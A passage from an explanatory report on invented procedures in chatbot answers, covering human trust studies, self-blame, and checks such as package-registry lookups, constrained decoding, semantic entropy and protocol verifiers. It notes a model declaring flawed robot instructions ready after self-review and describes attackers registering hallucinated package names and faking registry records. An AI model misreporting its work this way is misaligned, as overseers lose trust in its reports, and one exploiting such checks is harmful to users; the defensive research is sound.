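The doctors' list of relevant conditions included 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested and 38.7% of those the participants then listed. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so the participants' judgment added less than five percentage points. They were also no better at choosing what to do than the people without a model.

The same problem affects questions of fact. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 200 people answer difficult multiple-choice questions after reading a model's answer and explanation. The participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they did slightly worse than the model, getting 33% of those questions right against its 39%.

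Practical skill may help. In *Lost in Instructions* (Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), seven blind people used AI tools and the manufacturers' manuals to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set and repair a timer and an alarm clock. The AI tools gave confident but false information in 64% of their responses. A former carpenter completed three of the four organiser steps without help and all of the ring light steps. The other six completed none of the organiser steps and 39% of the ring light steps, although some had more experience with AI tools. The carpenter completed no steps for the timer or the clock either.

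One carpenter is weak evidence. Besides false information, another obstacle was that about 80% of the responses relied on colours, printed labels or figures, even when participants asked for something they could feel.

People without specialist skills can still catch some mistakes. Bean and colleagues saw users steer a model away from errors, and one user seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it. Webson, Loo and colleagues found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well. But an irrelevant instruction is probably easier to dismiss than an invented step that seems to belong.

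### Detail that looks like experience

Exact numbers and a fixed order may make a procedure look as though it came from experience. A reader told to "hold for five seconds" may assume that somebody tried three seconds and found it too short. No published experiment appears to have tested this with procedures, but Steyvers and colleagues tested whether longer explanations make factual answers more convincing.

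In this part of the research, 179 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with only a statement of the model's confidence. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

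With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was about 59 to 60%. If people do this badly with facts, they can't do much worse with procedures, at least when they have only the text to judge by. But these questions were hard, and the models got many of them wrong, so people may do better with everyday facts.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

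Readers may also miss errors in procedures when the writing is smooth. In Chang and colleagues' early trials, many of the annotators overlooked clear failures in text that read smoothly.

Readers pay some attention to the quality of the reasons they receive. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett studied how people revise their moral judgments after advice from a language model. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), which discusses this work, people seldom adopted advice with bad justifications. This attention to reasons may offer little protection against invented procedures, because language models are good at writing plausible reasons for them.

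### Advice that takes weeks to judge

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice that mattered little. Their well-being was no better than that of the control group.

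A participant who followed the advice and felt better had no control group to compare with, and might reasonably have credited the chatbot.

The trial didn't test invented procedures, and nearly all the advice was safe. General well-being is also a crude measure, since advice could help someone deal with a difficult manager without making them measurably happier. People may have overreported following advice, since 59.5% of those who had only discussed hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

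### Who gets the blame

A person whose attempt fails may decide that they did something wrong and try again instead of questioning the instructions. This can be a reasonable conclusion. Suppose a user believes that 5% of a chatbot's procedures are bad, that bad ones always fail, and that they themselves would make a mess of a good one 20% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the procedure is bad is

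> 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

The user is right to suspect their own work first. After a second failure, the chance that the procedure is wrong rises to about 57% if the attempts are independent. But if the user misreads the same step both times, the second failure adds little information.

Pressing two buttons is harder to get wrong. If the user would fail only 2% of the time, a single failure raises the chance that the procedure is bad to 72%. Self-blame is therefore most likely to hide invented procedures that take skill, such as a laboratory method or a stretch. How much a user should suspect the procedure also depends on what they expect from chatbots. Someone who thinks that half of all procedures are bad should put the chance at 83% after one failure, even for the harder task.

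No published experiment appears to have measured how often people blame themselves for following an invented procedure. Participants in Reddy's study directed much of their frustration at the AI tools. After repeated unclear answers about two parts, one typed "What the heck is A and B?" But the participants knew the researchers were studying how well the tools worked, so they could easily blame the tools instead of themselves. Someone alone in a kitchen may react differently. In *Generative Tutorial* (2026), 24 people carried out physical tasks with generated guidance, but the study left the effect of errors on users' interpretations and actions to future research.

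### Trying a procedure is a test

Unlike most dates, a procedure gets tested when someone follows it. A student can put the wrong year for a battle in an essay and never find out, because nothing the student does depends on it. A programmer who runs an invented install command usually sees an error at once, and nearly half of the ungrounded code in Dasu's study would have failed before it ran.

Trying a procedure also makes up for much of the knowledge or doubt a reader lacks. A user who knows nothing about dishwashers and fully believes the answer can still see that the panel is frozen. An invented procedure like this one is probably easier to catch than a false fact.

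Some procedures contain their own checks. In *Memory-Maze* (2024), a study of route instructions for guiding blind people, landmarks later in a description helped reveal and correct wrong turns. The dishwasher answer includes a check too, because the user will know something is wrong if the lights don't flash as described.

A model can also invent the sign that a step worked. In Reddy's study, an AI tool told participants to listen for a click that never came. A person who hears no click can't tell whether they did the step badly or the product doesn't click. Other answers sent participants looking for parts and controls that didn't exist. They usually recovered from answers about the wrong step, but false descriptions of parts and actions often left them stuck until a researcher helped. People who can see the product would probably notice a missing control sooner.

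*Successfully Guiding Humans with Imperfect Instructions* (Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé, 2024) measured how well people cope with flawed directions when they can test them. Participants moved through realistic 3D models of homes, following directions written by a language model. The researchers inspected 40 sets of these directions and found errors in 67.5%, such as a wrong turn or a room that wasn't on the route.

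In the basic version of the task, participants knew only that the directions might be imperfect. In a second version, a program highlighted phrases that were probably wrong, and in a third it also suggested corrections. All participants could press a button to check whether they had reached the right place.

The highlights raised the share of successful attempts by 6.7 percentage points, and the suggested corrections added another 2.2. Together they made success 13% more likely, which implies that about two-thirds of attempts succeeded without any marking. Each version had only about 90 attempts, so chance could account for some of the difference.

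These results support the argument from doing, since most people reached their destination even though most of the directions probably contained errors. But about a third of attempts failed, even though people could press a button that immediately and reliably showed whether they were in the right place. The button didn't show which phrase had misled them. People without highlights or suggestions also pressed it less often, and Zhao and colleagues think these people gave up because they didn't know where to search.

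The type of error probably also matters. *Less is More* (2021), an earlier study of generated directions, describes path errors as harder to recover from than landmark errors, because a wrong turn can put a person on a different route. This was an informal observation, not a measurement.

To compare how often readers notice invented steps and false facts, researchers could give people answers containing one or the other, chosen to seem equally plausible. The researchers would count how many errors people noticed while reading, and how many more they noticed after a chance to look things up or try the steps.

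### When trying it doesn't help

Following a procedure tests it only if the result comes in time and clearly shows whether the procedure worked, and if nobody is injured first. Invented procedures are hardest to catch when any of these conditions fails.

When results come late, a mistake can spread before anyone notices it. Suppose a chatbot invents a way of pruning apple trees in winter to get more fruit. A gardener who follows it won't see a crop until the following autumn, and by then may have pruned every tree in the garden and recommended the method to neighbours.

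The feedback is ambiguous, so even after the harvest the gardener is unsure whether the pruning helped. A poor crop could be due to the pruning, a late frost or a shortage of bees, and a good crop might have been better without the pruning. Another year won't settle the matter, because the weather will be different. The gardener could learn more by pruning only half of the trees, but few people who ask a chatbot for help will run an experiment.

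The most serious case is when harm can come before any sign of a mistake. Unsafe canned food can look and taste normal, so the cook may learn about the toxin only when somebody falls ill. Quick feedback doesn't always prevent harm. If an attacker has registered a package name that a model invented, the install command succeeds at once, and the harmful code may already have run.

The same conditions apply to factual errors that people act on, such as a wrong dose. They therefore predict the danger better than whether the model wrote a statement or a set of steps. In Bean's experiment, two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The case was imaginary, but a real patient who followed the second answer could die before learning it was wrong.

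## How to check a procedure

Trying a procedure is the most direct test of it, but anyone who could lose something by trying needs to find the mistakes beforehand. There are five things to check, in order of how much they establish:

1. The things the procedure names exist.
2. Its parameters match a trusted source.
3. Its steps are complete and in the right order.
4. The whole procedure reaches its goal.
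5. It does so safely.

The checks near the top are quick, and programs can do some of them. One failed check is reason enough to stop, but a procedure that passes one check can still fail any of those below it.

### One answer, five checks

Suppose a radiator is cold at the top, and a chatbot gives this constructed answer:

> Air is trapped in the radiator. Press the Purge button on your boiler to push the air upwards. Open the bleed valve at the top of the radiator with a radiator key, wait until water comes out, and close it. Then refill the system until the boiler's gauge reads 3 bar.

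The user first checks that the parts named in the procedure exist. The radiator has a bleed valve and the boiler has a gauge, but the boiler has no Purge button and its manual doesn't mention one, so the user crosses out that step. The other steps can still work, because opening the valve lets the air out.

The user next checks the parameters. The manual gives a pressure of 1 to 1.5 bar for a cold system, so the user changes the figure in the model's answer to 1.5. Many home boilers have a safety valve that opens at about 3 bar, so following the original answer might have made water run out of a pipe.

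The manual's instructions begin with switching the heating off and letting the water cool, but the model left out both steps. Nothing in the answer shows that they are missing, so the user can find the omission only by comparing the answer with a full set of steps or by knowing how heating systems work.

The user tests whether the corrected procedure works by carrying it out and turning the heating back on. The top of the radiator gets warm. If it had stayed cold, the cause might have been something other than air, even though the names, numbers and steps were all correct.

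The warm radiator doesn't show that the procedure was safe. Someone who opened the valve while the water was hot could scald a hand and still get the radiator warm. Safety is last on the list because it is the hardest to establish, but the user should think about what could go wrong before touching the valve.

Only the Purge step is an invention. The wrong pressure is a slip and the missing cooling step is an omission, but a user has to catch all three.

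Splitting up the work also helps when a language model does the checking. In PROBE, Zhang and colleagues found that all models detected hallucinations considerably better when they worked in separate steps than when they gave a single verdict. The models had the most trouble finding the relevant evidence, so a chatbot will probably check an answer better if the user pastes in the relevant page instead of the whole manual. PROBE covers summaries, answers to questions and rewritten text, so the benefit may differ for procedures.

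### Looking up the names

A program can check the names of software packages without human help. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes the usual method. The program collects the name of every package that the model's code loads. It drops the modules that come with Python, looks up the remaining names in the Python package registry (PyPI), and flags any that aren't there. For 15 common packages that have one name for loading and another for installing, it tries both names.

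Looking up a package name in the registry catches a made-up name only while nobody has registered it. Once an attacker publishes a package under that name, the lookup finds it, so the check fails just when the install command becomes dangerous. The lookup also doesn't cover the package's dependencies.

To narrow this gap, Hillah and colleagues added clues from the registry's record of each package. The program looks for packages that first appeared in the previous 180 days and have another suspicious feature. It then estimates the probability that the name is invented or belongs to an attacker:

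| What the program finds | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| The name isn't in the registry | 98% |
| A recent package with only one release | 40% |
| A recent package with no named author | 30% |
| A recent package with an empty or one-word description | 25% |

If several clues apply, the program uses the highest probability. A company could then block anything above 90% and have a person review anything above 20%.

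The probabilities change as people review the flags. For a recent package with no named author, the program starts as if 3 of 10 earlier flags had been right. If the next flag is a false alarm, the probability falls to 3 in 11, or 27%. After 20 false alarms in a row, it would be 3 in 30, or 10%.

Hillah and colleagues looked for invented packages in 1,734 pieces of code that six models wrote for 289 requests. None of the models invented a package for the 189 requests that reflected realistic use of well-known libraries. Churilov found higher rates of invention for newer models, perhaps because the tasks in that study left the models more to make up.

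The other 100 requests were for obscure or made-up libraries. On these, the clues added ten flags that a registry lookup would have missed. All ten were for two packages named in the requests, pyzenith and chartcraft. Both packages are real, and Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either is malicious. The test shows that the clues can identify new packages with thin records, but not that they can identify attacks.

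The program's stated probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because nearly all the flags were for names missing from PyPI, and the researchers also used PyPI to decide which flags were right. By that standard, all ten extra flags were wrong, so the test does not support the 30% figure, which began as the researchers' judgment.

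Raj and Sahu also used registry records to catch names that a lookup would miss. Most of their classifier's decisions depended on two features, the number of people maintaining the package and whether its record linked to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A handwritten rule using two features did as well as the trained classifier. An attacker could probably learn to fake such a record, for example by adding a GitHub link.

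### Allowing only real names

A developer can also stop a model from writing a made-up package name. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives every possible next token a score. *PackMonitor* describes a program that detects install commands in blocks of code and restricts only the package names in them. After "pip install", the program compares what the model has written of the name with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. It rules out every token that can't lead to a name on the list, and lets the model end the name only when it matches one completely.

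For example, a model might start to write "google-protobuf". Python programmers import a module called google.protobuf, but the list has no package called google-protobuf, so the program blocks the name before the model can finish it.

The researchers tested this on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 rounds of requests for each. The program reduced the share of answers containing a made-up package to zero, from between 1.8% and 11.6% depending on the model. Answers took 7% to 28% longer to write, and the models' scores on a standard programming test stayed the same.

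Two other remedies did worse. When the researchers had the model DeepSeek-Coder recheck its own answers, the number of made-up packages fell only from 155 to 113. Extra training on correct examples reduced the same model's rate of made-up packages from 16.1% to 2.7% in a separate test, but it also lowered the model's programming score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

The zero follows from the design, so it holds for any model, but it only means that the names the method checks are on the list. If an attacker registers google-protobuf, the next version of the list will include that name. The method as the researchers tested it also checks only names after "pip install", so it misses those in a separate file of required packages.

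A model blocked from naming invented packages may instead name a real one that doesn't suit the task. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens. Chatbot users can't add the blocking program, because only the people who run the model can change how it chooses tokens.

The same idea could work wherever a complete list exists. For example, a manufacturer could restrict its support chatbot to mentioning only the buttons on each machine. That would have blocked the instruction to press the Purge button, but not the dishwasher reset, which uses two real buttons, Start and Delay.

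### Asking the same question several times

Most parameters have no registry, but a program can look for signs that a model is guessing. The usual way is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes a well-known 2024 version by Farquhar and colleagues that measures "semantic entropy", or how widely the answers differ in meaning.

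The program first collects several answers to one question. A language model then groups the answers that mean the same thing. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" go into one group. Finally, the program calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. In a simple version, if p is the share of answers in a group, then

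> semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Suppose the user asks ten times what pressure the boiler needs. The model answers 1.5 bar four times, 2 bar three times and 3 bar three times. The semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten were different. A high value means the model may be guessing.

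The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because the entropy is then 0, just as it is when the model gives the right answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They collected wrong answers from four models on two sets of quiz questions, asked each question 15 more times, and separated the mistakes that the model repeated every time from those that varied.

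Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the mistakes varied, but 36% to 54% of the time when the same mistake was repeated. Guessing would give 50%. Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing because a repeated mistake always gets the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

Larger models made fewer mistakes that varied, but about as many repeated ones. This method may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve.

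*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small model's hallucinations were identical in all ten answers. Repetition may be more common among invented package names, since Spracklen's team found that 43% of the names they retested came back every time. On a newer test in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy ranked answers correctly only about 60% of the time, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 82%.

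Checking the procedure with a different model may help. On questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a mistake every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved detection by running the answer through a second model and training a small classifier on that model's internal activity. The improvement was largest when the second model was bigger and came from a different family.

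The choice of second model matters. In Raj and Sahu's study, a larger Llama model was given 85 requests that a smaller one had failed, and it succeeded on only 14. Churilov found that even models from different companies can invent the same package names. If two chatbots disagree about the boiler pressure, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong figure, so the user should check the manual even when they agree.

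All the tests of semantic entropy described here used short answers. Full procedures are harder to compare because good answers may use different methods. Bad answers may also agree on everything except the number that matters. Asking the model about one parameter at a time probably works better.

### Checking the steps of a laboratory protocol

Checking names and numbers doesn't reveal a missing step. Two systems from 2026 look for missing steps in laboratory protocols, which are written procedures for experiments.

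*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to mark each step of a biology protocol as right or wrong. The researchers started with published protocols and had language models make altered copies, usually with one error each. An error could be an unsuitable action, material or parameter, or an unmet prerequisite, as when a step uses a solution nobody has prepared.

The system reads the experimenter's request and the whole protocol, because a step that is fine by itself can be wrong given the step before it. It then gives an error score to each step and an overall score to the protocol. In a second round of training, the system was trained on pairs of protocols that differed in one detail, and learned to give the altered step a higher error score than the original.

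The test used 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. BioPRM caught 70% of the wrong steps and flagged 1.6% of the correct ones. When judging whole protocols, it caught 79.6% of those with an error and flagged 9.4% of the sound ones. No general model given only instructions did as well on both measures. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 75.5% of the faulty protocols but flagged half of the sound ones. Qwen3.8-flash-next flagged only 9.5% of the sound ones but caught 50.6% of the faulty ones.

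Part of this advantage comes from BioPRM's training on thousands of errors made in the same way as those in the test. It also caught only 49% of the unmet prerequisites. Readers are most likely to miss these errors too, because every line looks correct. The protocols had at most seven steps, and nobody carried them out.

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tries to repair the errors. The system marks a suspicious passage, proposes the smallest change that would fix it, and compares the new version with the original to check that nothing else has changed. If the repair fails this check, the system tries again, up to 12 times. If the available evidence doesn't settle what the protocol should contain, it leaves a question for a person.

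Before the test, the system worked through 400 faulty protocols with known corrections and stored what it had learned. The researchers then gave it 2,000 altered protocols, each with one error. Two language models scored the repairs against the original protocols, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Error | Type correctly identified | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
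| Deleted step | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Wrong parameter or material | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Two steps that contradict each other | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Vague instruction | 64.2% | 35.3 |

The system recognised nearly all the deleted steps but often failed to restore them properly. This makes sense because a later step may show that something is missing without showing how much of it to use or for how long. When two steps contradict each other, the right answer is often still in the text. But a model that fills a gap has to add details the text doesn't give, so its repair may also be invented and needs checking.

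The researchers also tested the system on 259 real errors from protocols written by teams in iGEM, a biology competition. It identified the type of error in 76.8% of them, compared with 43.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model it runs on, alone.

The tasks differ, so LabCompiler's much better rate for deleted steps isn't directly comparable with BioPRM's rate for unmet prerequisites. Every protocol in the LabCompiler test contained an error, so the results don't show how often the system would "repair" a sound protocol. Li and colleagues also didn't test the repaired protocols in a laboratory.

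### Running it where mistakes are cheap

Programmers can run unfamiliar code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep a program away from the computer's real files and passwords. A made-up package name or command option then causes an error without doing damage, and even malicious code has little to steal. But code can run without errors and still be wrong, as would have happened with much of the ungrounded code in Dasu's study. Programmers therefore also need to test whether the result is correct.

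Laboratories can also check a procedure by simulating it. For *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) built a virtual copy of a laboratory in which robots move small plates of samples between machines. A language model writes instructions, and the virtual robots carry them out. If an arm hits something, reaches too far or tries to pick up a plate that isn't there, the simulation stops and sends the model a description of the problem. The model then corrects the instructions and the simulation runs again.

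The task was to copy DNA, which requires a machine that repeatedly heats and cools the samples. Five of the six models left out the step of opening this machine before the robot put a plate inside, and they made the same mistake with the machine that measures the result. In the real laboratory, the robot would have driven the plate into a closed lid. GPT-5 got the instructions right the first time, and the other models produced physically possible ones within two or three runs.

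A simulation can check only what its builders included. This one has no model of liquids, chemical reactions or living cells. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote instructions that passed every check but left out the step of removing the seal from the plate before the measurement. A researcher noticed the omission, which would have spoiled the result.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could do without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would have put two plates in the same machine and asked it to review its own instructions several times. The model found and fixed that conflict, then declared the instructions ready, even though the robot would still have pushed plates into closed machines.

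The team also ran one of the system's protocols with real robots. The samples that should have produced a signal did, the others didn't, and the measurements were consistent with those a scientist got by hand. This is the study's strongest evidence that a procedure reached its goal, but it covers only one protocol.

### What an alarm is worth

How much to trust a checker's alarm depends on both the checker's accuracy in tests and what share of the procedures it checks are bad.

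Chang and colleagues trained a small judge model to find critical failures in procedures. It flagged 79.6% of the procedures that a majority of three people judged to be failing, and passed 81.4% of those they judged sound. If it checked 1,000 procedures, of which 100 fail, it would flag about 80 of the failing ones and 167 of the 900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 247 flags would be correct. The table compares this with a case in which half of the procedures fail.

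| | 10% of procedures fail | 50% of procedures fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failing procedures flagged | 80 | 398 |
| Sound procedures flagged | 167 | 93 |
| Failing procedures cleared | 20 | 102 |
| Sound procedures cleared | 733 | 407 |
| Alarms that are right | 32% | 81% |
| Clearances that are right | 97% | 80% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. The 10% column is closer to what users of the best recent models might face, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 8% of wikiHow tasks. In that column, two out of three alarms are false, and a user who keeps checking and finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the alarms.

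The 97% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because 90% of the procedures were sound before anyone checked them. When a procedure passes the check, its chance of failure drops from 10% to just under 3%. That may be low enough for a cake, but not for a jar of beans that could contain botulinum toxin.

Fewer false alarms would make a large difference. BioPRM also catches 79.6% of faulty protocols but flags only 9.4% of sound ones. If 10% of protocols were faulty, about 49% of its alarms would be right. In its own test, 89% of its alarms were right because about half of the protocols contained an error.

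A second judge could help too. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 63 of the 100 failing procedures and 31 of the 900 sound ones. About two-thirds of the procedures flagged by both would then be failing ones. Real judges probably make mistakes on the same confusing procedures, so the true share would be lower.

These calculations are approximate because Chang and colleagues measured the judge's rates on only 200 procedures. Each rate could easily be seven or eight percentage points too high or too low. If 10% of procedures are flawed and the judge clears between 73% and 88% of the sound ones, then between 25% and 42% of the procedures it flags are flawed.

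The judge also had a procedure from the web to compare each answer with, which most users don't have. Without one, it would probably do worse. Chang and colleagues warn that when safety is at stake, the judge's score can't replace expert review or carrying out the procedure.

### What a person without tools can do

Most people who ask a chatbot for instructions have no registry program, trained verifier or virtual laboratory. They can still do four things, some better supported by evidence than others.

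A user can check a procedure by asking for its source and opening it. Because models also invent citations, the user needs to find the step itself on the page, along with its numbers and the circumstances it applies to. For the radiator, the source is the manual for that model of boiler. The unconfirmed citations in Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontics study show why this check matters, but the study didn't measure how many bad procedures people catch with it.

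Few people will check every line of a ten-step answer, but they can **look up the number that would hurt someone or ruin something if it were wrong**. In the radiator answer, that number is the pressure. For a medicine, it is the dose. A canning recipe has so many such numbers, including processing time, acidity and jar size, that a cook should use a complete tested recipe instead of correcting the chatbot's version. This puts a little effort where a mistake would do the most harm. The advice is based on reasoning, not experimental results, and the check won't reveal a missing step.

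**A user can first try a step where a mistake can be undone or would do little harm.** For example, they can run a command on a copy of one photo before using it on the whole folder, or test a stain remover on a hidden corner of the carpet. Zhao's navigation study gives this advice some support, because participants could check whether they had arrived and usually succeeded despite flawed directions. But they were in a virtual home, where wrong turns did no harm. The advice doesn't apply to a pickle recipe or a change of medicine, where the first trial may be harmful.

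It helps to **ask an open question**, such as "How do I fix a radiator that is cold at the top?", which lets the model choose a method. "How long do I hold the Purge button?" assumes that the button exists, and models often accept such assumptions. The planted-name tests in software and medicine are good evidence of this. The evidence that wording alone makes a difference is weaker, because Dasu and colleagues tried each request in only one wording.

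Asking again in different words can also help, preferably in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur with any wording. If the second answer leaves out the Purge button, the user has good reason to check the manual. The button may not exist even if both answers mention it, but the user can look at the boiler to find out.
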